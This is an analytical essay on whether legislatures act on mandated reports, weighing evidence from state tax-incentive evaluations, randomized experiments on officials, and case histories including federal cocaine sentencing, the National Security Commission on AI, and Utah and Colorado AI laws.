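California's audit office told NLPES that it prefers to let its reports "speak for themselves" and does not try to publicise them. It mainly briefs the legislator who asked for the audit and relevant committee staff. That may be one reason so many of its recommendations never get into a bill, but nobody seems to have made a comparable count for an office that promotes its reports.

In the previous survey, NLPES's *Who We Are and What We Do* (2019), 34 offices answered a question about what seemed to affect which reports legislators used most. Of these, 29 chose relevance to legislative debate, 17 chose financial implications and 17 chose media interest. The listed answers did not include hearings or any other procedure, so the survey can't show that procedures matter less than relevance.

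Six offices wrote in their own answers, and three of those were about a committee or a bill. One office said that use depends on the will and interest of its oversight committee. Another mentioned the committee recommending a bill to carry out the report. A sunset office said legislators use its reports mainly because a bill must pass for the agency to continue. These are only three offices' opinions, though they were offered unprompted.

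The same survey suggests that including draft bills would be an easy improvement. Although 22 of the 34 offices often or usually recommend legislative action, 26 rarely or never provide a draft bill. The Texas sunset commission and California's Law Revision Commission both provide draft bills, and both have high adoption rates.

### Hearings on tax incentives

Tax incentives are useful for comparing procedures because many states have passed similar laws on evaluating them within a few years of each other. They are credits, exemptions and deductions meant to attract businesses or create jobs. Many are permanent in the tax code, so legislators do not have to renew them with each budget. *States Take the Lead in Evaluating and Improving Tax Incentives* (Pearson, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025) reports that no state evaluated its incentives regularly and rigorously in 2012, and that more than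 two-thirds now do.

Some of the laws also require hearings, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Strategies for Evaluating Tax Incentives* (2014) describes two such requirements. In Indiana, a legislative commission was to hold public hearings and make recommendations to the full Legislature. In Mississippi, the chairs of both chambers' tax committees were to hold at least one hearing a year on the results.

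Three years later, Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Are Improving Tax Incentives for Jobs and Growth* (2017) rated all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Pew's staff read the laws and evaluations and interviewed at least one official in every state. To be rated "leading", a state had to require regular evaluations, produce rigorous ones and have a way of using them to make policy. Pew concluded that improvements are more likely when a formal process, such as a hearing, ensures that lawmakers consider the results.

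The ratings can't support that conclusion, because a state could meet the third requirement either by having a formal process or by having already changed its incentives in line with an evaluation. The rating therefore mixes the supposed cause with the effect. Even if hearings made no difference, the leading states would include some that had changed their laws.

Changes enacted after 2017 provide a fairer test. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Tax Incentive Evaluations Have Changed Policy* (2019) is a running list of examples, with entries up to May 2025. The table groups the listed states by their 2017 rating and counts those where lawmakers later enacted a change to at least one incentive or similar programme.

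| Rating in 2017 | States (including D.C.) | With a later change on Pew's list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Making progress | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| Trailing | 23 | 5 | 22% |

The leading states did much better than the rest, but this is only a correlation. Pew picked the examples for a newsletter and may have watched the leading states more closely. Some entries, including Florida's from 2023, do not mention an evaluation. Massachusetts, which Pew had rated as trailing, had started regular reviews by the time it changed its law. Even if the gap is real, it could be due to better evaluations or more interested legislators rather than to hearings.

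Pew also has a stake in the answer because it recommends these procedures to states. Pearson and several co-authors work on the subject at Pew, and they write that Pew's research "both informed and followed" the spread of evaluation.

States also did not adopt these laws at random. Legislators in several states wanted evaluations because they already doubted that the incentives worked, and they might have cut some of them anyway. Hawaii closed an incentive for high-tech companies in 2010, six years before it required regular evaluations. A legislature can also act on a study without any of these procedures. California had no regular process when it replaced its Enterprise Zone Program in 2013, after several one-off studies had found the program ineffective at raising employment.

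### Two states where the law changed

The two cases that Pew Charitable Trusts describes in most detail are from Florida and Maryland. In both, an expiry date may have mattered more than the procedure for considering the report.

Florida had given tax breaks to businesses in distressed areas for more than 30 years. In 2014 legislative staff found that the programme was a much worse investment than the state's other incentives. It mostly rewarded businesses for things they would have done in Florida anyway, and the areas it covered were generally doing worse than similar areas outside it. Legislators asked for more analysis and a list of alternatives. They received both in 2015 and let the programme expire at the end of that year.

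A Maryland tax credit for restoring historic buildings was due to expire in 2017. Legislative staff praised the limits on its cost but found that the scoring system did not always favour the projects with the greatest economic benefits. In 2016 lawmakers changed the scoring system and renewed the credit for five years.

Florida's legislators could follow the evaluation by not renewing the programme. Oklahoma's did the same in 2021 with a tax credit for coal production, after a commission recommended letting it expire. When a report recommends ending something that is already about to end, legislators can follow the recommendation without a vote.

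Virginia lawmakers had to pass a bill to end two coal tax credits, one for mining companies and one for electricity generators. The credits had cost the state nearly $300 million between fiscal 2010 and 2018. The legislature's audit commission found that they were obsolete and caused economic losses, and in 2021 Governor Ralph Northam signed the bill. Pew Charitable Trusts presents this as a case of lawmakers following the commission's recommendation, but does not say whether a hearing played any part.

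The same office can also have very different results with different reports. In 2019 Washington's audit committee recommended extending a tax exemption for work on large private aircraft, which was due to expire in July 2021. Its staff briefed the Senate's budget committee just before that committee heard a bill to extend the exemption. The bill passed in 2020, and Governor Jay Inslee signed it despite its cost of $11.6 million every two years, while vetoing many other bills to save money. By contrast, lawmakers did not clarify the purpose of a tax exemption for newspapers until 2023, 14 years after the committee recommended it. Because the aircraft exemption also had an expiry date and a bill to extend it, it's impossible to say how much the briefing contributed.

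### A closer test of evaluation laws

*Tax Expenditure and Transparency Laws in the U.S.*, a preliminary study by Rodriguez and Tortarolo (2025), comes closest to providing causal evidence. States passed their evaluation laws in different years between 1999 and 2019, so the study could compare changes in each state around the year of its law with changes elsewhere at the same time. It found that the tax breaks states reported rose by an average of 14% after the laws, while tax revenue and direct spending did not detectably change.

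If states had really granted 14% more in tax breaks, they should have collected less tax. Rodriguez and Tortarolo therefore conclude that the laws mostly revealed existing tax breaks, but this isn't evidence that legislators used the information.

The study's result is not good evidence that legislatures ignored the recommendations, either. Its margin of error on tax revenue is about 4% in either direction, and ending a few credits would change a state's total revenue by much less than that. A legislature could follow every recommendation in a typical year without the study detecting it.

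The study treats the timing of the laws as close to random, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's account of legislators adopting them because they had doubts about their incentives. It also measures the effect of whole evaluation laws and does not separate laws that require a hearing from those that don't. The study would be much more useful here if it counted repeals and amendments and compared laws with and without hearings. Until such a study exists, the evidence that a compulsory hearing leads to new law is correlational at best.

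### Giving one committee the job

Many recommendations fail because no legislator puts them in a bill. A committee responsible for the reports should help, and Colorado's experience suggests that it does.

In 2019 a Colorado interim committee studied the state auditor's evaluations of tax breaks. The committee referred five bills and asked another committee to consider repealing tax breaks that were obsolete or unused. In 2020 legislators introduced nine bills that reflected the evaluations and the advice the committee had heard. Four had become law by June, and two were awaiting the governor's signature.

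Four out of nine is a respectable rate, but three of the four laws repealed tax breaks that probably had few defenders, such as a deduction for business losses from before 1987. The committee's work also led to a permanent committee on tax policy, and several of its measures became law in 2022. In 2023, legislators repealed ten incentives that the auditor had found were seldom used. Colorado's committees seem good at getting obsolete provisions repealed, which is useful but doesn't show whether a committee can overcome opposition.

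Montana had a similar arrangement with a worse result. Its Revenue Interim Committee reviewed two tax credits in 2021–22, for student scholarship organisations and innovative education, and then requested two bills. The bill to revise the credits failed, while the bill to change the schedule for future reviews passed in 2023.

Hawaii's experience suggests that requiring evaluations isn't enough either. *Tax Incentive Evaluation in 2016* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2016) reported that Hawaii, Colorado and Virginia had all passed laws that year requiring legislative auditors to evaluate incentives in rotation. Pew's later list of changes has several entries for Colorado and Virginia but none for Hawaii. Colorado's committee might explain part of the difference, but three states are far too few to tell, and Hawaii may have made changes that Pew did not list.

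In some cases the person in charge matters more than the committee. Repeated evaluations had found problems with Maryland's enterprise zones before a delegate, Julie Palakovich Carr, led a study group that met nine times in 2021 with people involved in the programme. Legislation followed in 2022. A committee removed several of the evaluators' proposals, but the legislation still improved data reporting and clarified the programme's goals. A statute can't easily require this kind of informal effort by one legislator.

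### What Virginia and Maine thought was wrong

Legislatures have sometimes investigated why their own studies achieve so little. The Virginia legislature in the 1970s and the Maine legislature in the 1990s both concluded that the wrong people were doing the studies.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Report of the Commission on the Legislative Process* (1976) recommended sending studies to standing committees, the permanent committees that consider bills. Virginia often used special commissions instead, whose members spent months learning a subject and then had to explain it to a standing committee that had taken no part in the work. The report also cited a 1967–68 survey of 300 legislators in four other states. Fewer than half were satisfied with their study councils, and few could name half of the studies they had been assigned to.

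The report gives figures from a ranking of all fifty states. Of the 19 that relied heavily on standing committees all year, 84% ranked as "most effective" at studies and other work between sessions, compared with 32% of the other 31. But the report also describes a rating in which a state could lose marks because its committees stopped meeting between sessions. If the ranking used the same criterion, it partly measured whether states used standing committees all year, which makes it weaker evidence that the practice works. Pew's ratings have the same problem.

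The Maine Legislature's *Special Committee to Review the Study Commission Process* (1998) reports that Maine authorised 52 studies in 1977, all but one by legislative order. In 1997, it created 30 of 38 studies by statute. Legislators were a minority on most of the resulting commissions, often holding a quarter of the seats or fewer, and some commissions had no legislators. Agency officials and interest groups filled many of the other seats and sometimes chaired the commission.

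The special committee, which made 15 recommendations, wanted legislators to do most studies themselves in groups of 3 to 13. The leaders of each chamber would choose the groups' members. The committee's own five members were legislative officers and staff, who may have had their own reasons to prefer studies that the Legislature controlled.

The commissions that Maine disliked can reduce opposition to a bill, because an industry and its critics are unlikely to fight a proposal they both agreed to as members. California's Law Revision Commission probably gets a similar benefit from consulting affected groups. A committee of legislators might produce a report faster but not discover the opposition until the bill comes up for a vote.

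Neither Virginia nor Maine counted how many studies had led to law under the old and new arrangements. Their conclusions are the opinions of experienced people, and Maine's change from orders to statutes would have been a good opportunity to check them. A researcher could still compare the outcomes of the 1977 studies with those of the 1997 studies, although the questions legislators referred for study may have become harder in the meantime.

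### Making someone respond

A duty to respond requires a named official to say what will happen to a recommendation. Rhode Island has a strong version for tax incentives. After each evaluation, the governor must recommend in the budget proposal whether to continue, reform or end the incentive. This puts the governor's position in a document that legislators will discuss anyway.

Some evidence suggests that this has not been enough. Pew Charitable Trusts' *A Look at How States Report Tax Expenditures and Evaluate Tax Incentives* (2019), a memo to a research group in Rhode Island, suggested that the state connect its evaluations more closely to the legislative process. Rhode Island also has no entry on Pew's list of changes. Both are weak evidence, because Pew gives similar advice to many states and its list is incomplete.

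Britain has a broader duty to respond. The Law Commission of England and Wales recommends legal reforms, and governments had left some of its reports waiting for years. The Law Commission Act 2009 requires the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, to report to Parliament every year on which of the commission's proposals the government has implemented. The report must also give the government's plans for the others and its reasons for any decision not to implement one.

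It would be hard to tell whether this duty caused any later rise in the share of proposals that became law, because two other changes in 2010 could also have affected how many bills passed. After a trial, the House of Lords adopted a procedure that reduces the time the commission's uncontroversial bills take in the main chamber. A new government also took office that year.

The two reforms should have had different effects, though, because the special procedure helps only uncontroversial bills, while the duty covers every proposal. The duty would be a more plausible explanation if implementation also rose for controversial proposals. If it rose only for bills that could use the procedure, the main obstacle was probably a lack of parliamentary time.

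In theory, a duty to respond should help most with recommendations that nobody has considered, because an official who must write about each one has to read it and may find some easy to accept. The duty should do little for a proposal that a governor or committee chair already opposes, because "we do not agree" is a complete response. Apart from this argument, the main evidence for duties to respond is the gap between California's agencies and its lawmakers, which has other likely causes.

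### Deadlines that fit the session

Virginia and Maine also complained that reports arrived too late. This diagnosis is more convincing, because part of it follows from the calendar.

In Maine, an ordinary law takes effect 90 days after the session ends. The Legislature adjourned on June 20, 1997, so a study created by such a law could not begin until September 19. Appointing members took more time, so the commission would first meet in early October at best, about two months before legislators returned. Commissions often had to narrow their questions to finish in time. If one still needed more time, the Legislature sometimes had to pass another bill to extend the deadline, usually after it had gone by.

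The special committee's solution was to create studies by an order of the Legislature, which does not need the governor's signature or a 90-day wait. Reports would then be due in early November or early December, depending on the session. This would give a commission more time, but the Maine Legislature offered no figures on whether more of the commission's proposals would become law.

Virginia already had earlier due dates, but many commissions ignored them. Legislators received stacks of reports just before and during the session, when they had hundreds of bills to read. The 1976 report proposed that the General Assembly refuse to consider any study that arrived after October 1 of the year before the session. The draft bill would have barred anyone from distributing a late report to members or anyone else until the session was over.

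The same report also proposed limits on ordering studies. In the previous session, members of the Virginia General Assembly had turned several bills that would have changed the law into bills that ordered a study. The report called this "procedural" manoeuvring and proposed banning it unless the governor requested the change or every member of the chamber agreed. This is some evidence that face-saving mandates were a familiar practice in Virginia, though the report gives no count beyond "several".

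If a legislature refused late reports, a commission that wanted its proposals considered would have a strong reason to finish on time. But an agency that did not want legislators to act would have a reason to be late, since it could keep its findings out of the session by filing on October 2. The rule would have given California's Highway Patrol a legal excuse for holding back its report on farm vehicles. A safer rule would accept late reports and require the agency's head to explain the delay to the committee in person.

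## Experiments on whether lawmakers respond to information

The comparisons between states and procedures share a weakness: legislatures choose which subjects to order reports on. Suppose a legislature orders reports on ten subjects it already plans to act on and passes laws on six of them, but passes a law on only one of ten subjects without reports. Reports would seem to raise the chance of a law from 10% to 60%, even if nobody read them. If the legislature had instead ordered the reports to postpone awkward decisions, they would seem to lower that chance.

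Random assignment removes this selection effect. If researchers choose at random which legislators receive information, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, including in how much they already wanted to act. If the groups then behave more differently than chance can explain, the cause must be the information or the way it was delivered.

### Briefings on pending bills

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, ran an experiment with 76 House members and 16 bills on veterans' affairs in an unnamed state legislature, while working as an intern for its Veterans Caucus. A lottery assigned each member four of the bills. Zelizer met nearly all the members one to one, explained the problem each of those bills addressed, its cost and how it would change the law, and left a short written report. The caucus did not endorse any of the bills.

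Members co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the others. That is a relative increase of more than 60%, but it amounts to about one extra co-sponsor for every 19 times Zelizer briefed a member on a bill.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings criticized the bill. Among members who were not briefed, 93% voted for it, and briefed members were about 17 percentage points less likely to do so. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some members were apparently reacting to a flaw that no longer existed. The bill still passed. Zelizer singled it out after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that an out-of-date report can still affect votes.

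The briefings mainly persuaded members who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on others. In the veto player model, a report that persuades only likely supporters seldom changes the law, so this result suggests that reports on contested subjects are unlikely to do so.

The effect might also be smaller elsewhere, because this legislature had no committee dedicated to veterans and no registered veterans' lobbyists, so members had few other sources of information. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), shows that after the legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member co-sponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Co-sponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. This before-and-after comparison is not an experiment, but it is some of the better evidence that having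 a committee in charge matters.

Co-sponsorship usually comes early in a bill's life, and legislators may learn the same facts later without a briefing. *The democratic dilemma among elites* found that legislators' beliefs about what proposals would cost were inaccurate and biased, and that expert research improved them. But by the time legislators voted, they seemed to rely on accurate beliefs. If that is typical, some briefings speed up support that would have come anyway.

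### Meetings with researchers

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a trial of longer relationships between researchers and congressional offices. The trial began in 2019 with 96 offices. The programme's staff asked each office in the treatment group what evidence it needed on child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers the staff had trained for this role. The control group received research-based material that was already public.

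Over the next six months, about 23% more of the treated offices introduced a bill with research language in it. Their staff also rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand issues (conceptual use), but no more highly as a direct basis for policy (instrumental use).

It is hard to say how much the change in wording matters. The coders looked for calls for new research as well as references to studies and findings, so a bill that only ordered another report could have counted as a success. The trial did not test whether any of the bills became law.

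Treated offices were no more likely than the others to introduce at least one child or family bill. However, 92% of the offices introduced one, which left little room for an increase, so this result does not show that contact with experts fails to produce bills.

### Whether governments act on what they learn

The best evidence that research can change policy, and not just what officials say about it, comes from an experiment with Brazilian mayors. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, sampled 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session. The presenter described trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes, and handed out a short brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent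 such letters.

About 32% of the control group used the letters. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 21. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the use of letters by about 4 points. The smaller figure is the better guide to reporting mandates, because a statute that makes an agency offer information can't make legislators take it in.

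This is a true experiment on elected officials, but they were mayors rather than legislators. Brazilian mayors have considerable power to set policy alone, and the letters were cheap and uncontroversial. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied what 30 US cities did with evidence they had produced themselves. The cities had worked with a behavioural science team on 73 trials, most of which tested the wording of letters, emails or other messages to residents. Because the trials randomised residents rather than officials, the study was not an experiment on policymakers.

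Conditions were unusually favourable to adoption. City staff had helped design the messages, and legal and political objections had been dealt with before each trial began. Afterwards, the city received a presentation and a report a few pages long. Still, cities adopted the tested message in 27% of cases. The results made little difference to adoption, which was 30% where the message had clearly worked and 25% where it had not.

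Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending some version of the message. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) where they had, but kept the message in 6 of 52 cases (12%) where the trial had introduced a new one. When they dropped a new message, they usually stopped sending anything. Existing and new messages may have differed in other ways, but the gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city.

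The closest equivalent in a legislature may be the difference between amending a bill that is going to pass anyway and starting a new one. If the analogy holds, a report that suggests new wording for a renewal bill should be adopted much more often than one that proposes a law nobody has begun to write. That would help explain the high adoption rate in Texas, though city letters are very different from statutes.

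City employees whose departments had dropped a successful message said that having decision-makers treat it as a priority would have helped most. They ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders near the bottom. The cities' decisions fit that answer, since adoption rose only from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials may sincerely prefer policies that work and still not get round to adopting them.

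Pereira and Zelizer (2026), in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, randomly assigned 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the UK to a two-hour course on using evidence or to one on citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved participants' understanding of statistics and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it.

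### A briefing compared with a filed report

None of the four main studies tested anything much like a document filed with a clerk.

| Study | What officials received | Were officials randomly assigned? | Outcome closest to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Private briefing and short report | Yes, state legislators | Votes on one contested bill |
| Crowley and colleagues | Meetings with researchers | Yes, congressional offices | Wording of bills introduced |
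| Hjort and colleagues | 45-minute session and short brief | Yes, mayors | Use of reminder letters |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Short report and presentation | No | Use of the tested message |

In each experiment, someone explained the findings in person. But under California's rules, members receive a summary of at most one page and have to ask for the full report. Agencies that also present their reports to a committee, as some evaluation offices routinely do, come closer to the conditions in the experiments.

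The two trials provide a little evidence on what documents achieve alone, though neither compared having documents with having none. In Brazil, the organisers emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and relatively few clicked on it. In the congressional trial, the control group had access to public research material, so the 23% difference is roughly what personal contact added to documents.

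Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) emailed fact sheets to state legislators, which is closer to filing a report with them. Their paper, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, examined how legislators used research in public discussion, not which laws they enacted.

Written messages can change legislators' votes when they contain political information. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave the results for each district to a random half of the legislature. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Agency reports rarely contain such information, and an agency that polled voters to support its recommendations would probably annoy the legislature.

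The experiments also provided information at a more useful time. Zelizer briefed members on pending bills, and the Brazilian mayors were about to begin new terms. A required report arrives on a date set by statute years earlier, and there may be no bill for it to support at that point. For these reasons, the effects in the experiments are probably larger than those of an ordinary mandated report that nobody presents or follows up.

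However, a legislature that has asked for a report may care more about the subject than members randomly chosen for a briefing. In Zelizer's experiments, members who shared an office with a briefed colleague also responded, nearly 80% as strongly as if they had been briefed themselves. One committee member who reads a report closely might therefore influence several who don't.

### Why trials seldom measure enactment

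An experiment on whether information leads to law has to randomise bills or subjects, not legislators, because a bill passes or fails for the whole legislature. Zelizer randomised bills in a bipartisan caucus of first-term members. A lottery determined which of the members' bills the caucus would discuss. The analysis covered 25 bills, nine of which were chosen.

Discussion increased the number of co-sponsors from the other party. It was estimated to lower the passage rate by 5 percentage points from a base of 29%, but the standard error was 18 points, so the result is compatible with discussion stopping every bill or doubling the share that passed. A trial would need about 700 bills to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 29% to 39%, more than most legislatures could supply on subjects that have had a report.

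Outside the experiment, the caucus discussed a bill that would have required booster seats for children up to age twelve. In that discussion, members apparently did not consider how conservative activists would react. The bill passed both chambers easily, but the activists then objected, and legislators recalled it from the governor's desk and killed it.

The trials described here can show that information sometimes changes what officials support, but not whether requiring a report makes new law more likely. None of them randomly assigned a statutory reporting mandate, a deadline, a required hearing or a duty to respond.

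A larger trial, registered as *Mobilizing Climate Change Legislation in Brazil* (Dal Bó 2026), does measure enactment. It is under way in 2,500 municipalities and is due to end on December 14, 2026. In 2,000 of them, local legislators see online messages about a ready-to-pass bill on adapting to climate change, and in half of those a second campaign encourages citizens to lobby for it. The outcomes include the number of bills introduced and approved. Comparing these municipalities with the other 500 should show whether promoting a finished bill gets it enacted. The Texas sunset commission's staff do something close to this. The trial won't show whether a report would add anything, because it varies the messages and the lobbying but not the evidence behind the bill.

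## Case histories: reports that led to law and reports that did not

A case history can follow a report from the mandate to the final vote, which the experiments on legislators could not do. But nobody can know what the legislature would have done without the report, so it matters what else was pushing lawmakers in the same direction.

### Cocaine sentences

In 1986 Congress set minimum prison terms for cocaine trafficking by weight. The five-year minimum applied to 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder, a ratio of 100 to 1. A 1988 act added a minimum term for a first offence of possessing crack, a penalty that applied to no other drug. In 1994 Congress ordered the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines federal judges use, to study the difference and recommend whether to keep it. The commission responded with its *1995 Report to the Congress* (1995), the first of four reports.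 The commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015) recounts the sequence.

| Year | What the commission did | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Opposed the 100-to-1 ratio, then voted to treat the two drugs equally in its guidelines | Rejected the guideline change and ordered another study |
| 1997 | Asked Congress again to revisit the ratio | Left the law alone |
| 2002 | Recommended at most 20 to 1, and no minimum term for simple possession | Left the law alone |
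| 2007 | Urged Congress to act, and made its own guideline for crack more lenient | Let the guideline change stand |
| 2010 | | Set the ratio at 18 to 1 and repealed the minimum term for simple possession |

The U.S. Sentencing Commission complained in its *2007 Report to the Congress* that Congress had acted on none of its proposals for changing the statutes. Congress did not act until August 3, 2010, fifteen and a half years after the first report, so an adoption rate calculated before then would have been zero.

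The commission could only recommend changes to the minimum terms, because they were set by statute, and Congress could ignore its recommendations without consequence. The commission could also change the guidelines, and those changes take effect unless Congress passes a law to stop them. When the commission did this in 1995, Congress had to decide within months, and it blocked the change. This fits the theory about default outcomes. It also shows that a rule can force a legislature to decide without making it more likely to agree.

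The commission now says the 2010 act implemented its long-held recommendations. That is true of its 2002 recommendations, but by then the commission had moved from recommending equal treatment to recommending a 20-to-1 ratio. Senators Jeff Sessions and Orrin Hatch had introduced a bill with that ratio in December 2001, before the commission recommended it. So the act may match the advice closely partly because the commission had learned what legislators would accept.

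By 2010, the Supreme Court had also weakened the old policy. It made the guidelines advisory in 2005 and allowed judges to use a different ratio within them in 2007, although judges still had to respect the statutory minimums. The 2008 election then brought in a President who wanted to end the disparity. The reports deserve some credit for the courts' part in this change, because the Supreme Court drew on the commission's findings in its 2007 decision, years before the reports influenced a majority in Congress.

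Later figures suggest that the commission was right. Federal courts sentenced 4,730 people for crack offences in 2010 and 2,366 in 2014, while crack use continued to decline. The number of offenders had already started falling after 2008, and the commission could not find out whether state prosecutors had taken over some of the cases. Still, these figures give no sign that waiting fifteen years protected anyone.

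### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 and asked it for recommendations on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

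The commission began work in 2019 and produced several interim reports before its 756-page final report in March 2021. In *Joint Written Testimony*, given to the House that month, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) said they had delivered recommendations "on a continuous basis" and had drafted legislative text to help Congress move quickly.

The commission's best-documented success came three months before its final report, in the defence act that Congress approved in December 2020. The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the act, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security and Boosted Big Tech* (Simonite, 2021). ExecutiveGov (2021), a news site on government contracting, gives the commission's figure as "over 19". One provision directed the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in AI specialists from industry. Another had the director of the Pentagon's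 Joint AI Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defence.

The next defence act included more of the commission's recommendations. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik offered 11 amendments based on the commission's work, and the House Armed Services Committee adopted them by voice vote, according to Langevin's announcement on Vote Smart. Lamberth (2021), at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found several of the recommendations in the final act but wanted stronger measures to recruit talent and more money for research infrastructure.

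This is hard to turn into an adoption rate because 19 is the commission's own count, and it is unclear how many proposals Congress had received by then or how many of the 19 it enacted in full. For comparison, Jordan Tama found that about 31% of recommendations from national security commissions set up without a crisis were fully adopted, according to a summary of his research by FDD (2025), another think tank.

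The draft text must have helped, but the commission had at least three other advantages. The first was the annual defence bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, and Congress enacted the bill for 2021 over President Trump's veto. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had also gone through the defence bill, long after the commission had closed. A proposal on military AI might therefore have got into the bill without a commission behind it.

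The commission also had influential supporters in Congress. Langevin and Stefanik, the chairman and ranking member of the House subcommittee that dealt with military technology, had led the effort to create the commission, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. They were interested in the subject before the commission reported anything.

Many of the commission's recommendations asked the government to buy more AI, hire more people and spend more on research, which suited both the Pentagon and the companies that sell to it. Congress might have been much slower to adopt restrictions on the same companies. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Simonite that the commission was "extraordinarily conflicted". Ylli Bajraktari, its executive director, replied that most of its members came from outside the tech industry. Ben Winters, a lawyer at a privacy group, complained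 that the commission had not recommended comprehensive privacy legislation.

The commission's broader proposals offer a rough way to separate the effect of the draft text from that of the defence bill. The commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, a technology council led by the Vice President, and an immigration strategy for skilled workers. These proposals needed support from well beyond the armed services committees. Congress does not appear to have adopted them in anything close to their proposed form, which suggests that a suitable bill mattered more than suitable wording. But they were also more expensive or more divisive, so this comparison also has a selection effect.

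In section 247 of the defence act for 2022, Congress also required the Secretary of Defense to say whether the department would implement each recommendation in the final report, and to give a plan for doing so or a reason for refusing, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*. As with California's audits, only the executive, not the legislature, had to explain its inaction.

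### Utah's AI office and its repeal date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024. It required businesses to tell customers they were dealing with generative AI if the customers asked. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to tell their customers without being asked. The act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Before November 30 each year, the office must report to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee on what it has learned and recommend legislation.

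The act was set to be repealed on May 1, 2025, so lawmakers had only one regular session, early that year, to keep it in force. The office's first report was due a few weeks before that session. That timing is close to ideal, although the office had only about half a year to gather information.

Lawmakers extended the act to July 2027. They also narrowed the disclosure rules, so that professionals must disclose without being asked only in high-risk interactions. They passed a separate law on mental health chatbots, the subject the office had chosen for its first project.

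The extension is poor evidence that the report mattered. Lawmakers had to pass something before May or lose a year-old act, and Utah's legislators routinely extend most expiring rules. Businesses also had an obvious interest in narrower disclosure rules. The chatbot law is better evidence, because the approaching repeal date gave nobody a reason to pass it. But the office's staff could also work with legislators directly, and may have influenced them more in meetings than through the annual report.

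### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado passed its AI Act, the first broad state law on the use of AI in decisions about people's jobs, housing, health care and education. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite what he called "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act was to take effect in February 2026. Another 2024 law gave a task force until February 2025 to recommend changes.

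The task force's report mostly described disagreements. It listed some changes that people seemed to agree on, some they might agree on with more time, and some they firmly disagreed on. A legislator could not have turned most of it into a bill. Attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 session. In an August special session, legislators moved the start date to June 30, 2026, without settling the dispute.

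On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act with narrower rules on automated decisions. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the original law will never take effect. The replacement starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

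*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by another law firm, Goodwin, gives a report much of the credit for the new law. It says that concerns about overregulation led to the creation of a bipartisan legislative committee, whose report recommended the changes that lawmakers then adopted. Part of this account cannot be right, because it lists an agreement by EU bodies in May 2026 among the developments that prompted the committee. The Colorado bill passed in the middle of that month, so the committee must already have done its work.

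Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* instead describes the new law as the result of years of negotiation between people who wanted stronger consumer protection and people worried about the cost to companies. A report could still have helped by recording a deal once the parties had reached it, but it would then have been more a product of the agreement than its cause. CBS News reported that the bill's sponsors included the Senate President and the majority leaders of both chambers, so the leadership was very unlikely to block it.

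The start date probably did more to force a decision than either report. If legislators did nothing before then, rules that the governor and much of the industry disliked would take effect. Similarly, the old farm law sets high price supports if Congress fails to agree, so the people who most dislike that outcome have to negotiate. But legislators could postpone the start date, just as they can extend a sunset clause, and doing so in 2025 removed the pressure for another ten months.

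Reports and deadlines don't always make a law stronger. Colorado's lawmakers changed their law after getting advice, and the new version puts fewer duties on companies and doesn't require impact assessments. Whether that is a success depends on one's view of the original act.

### New York's missing commission

In July 2019 Governor Andrew Cuomo signed a law creating a temporary commission to study how to regulate AI, robotics and automation. Its report was due by the end of 2020. The commission does not seem to have published one, and there is no clear sign that it ever met.

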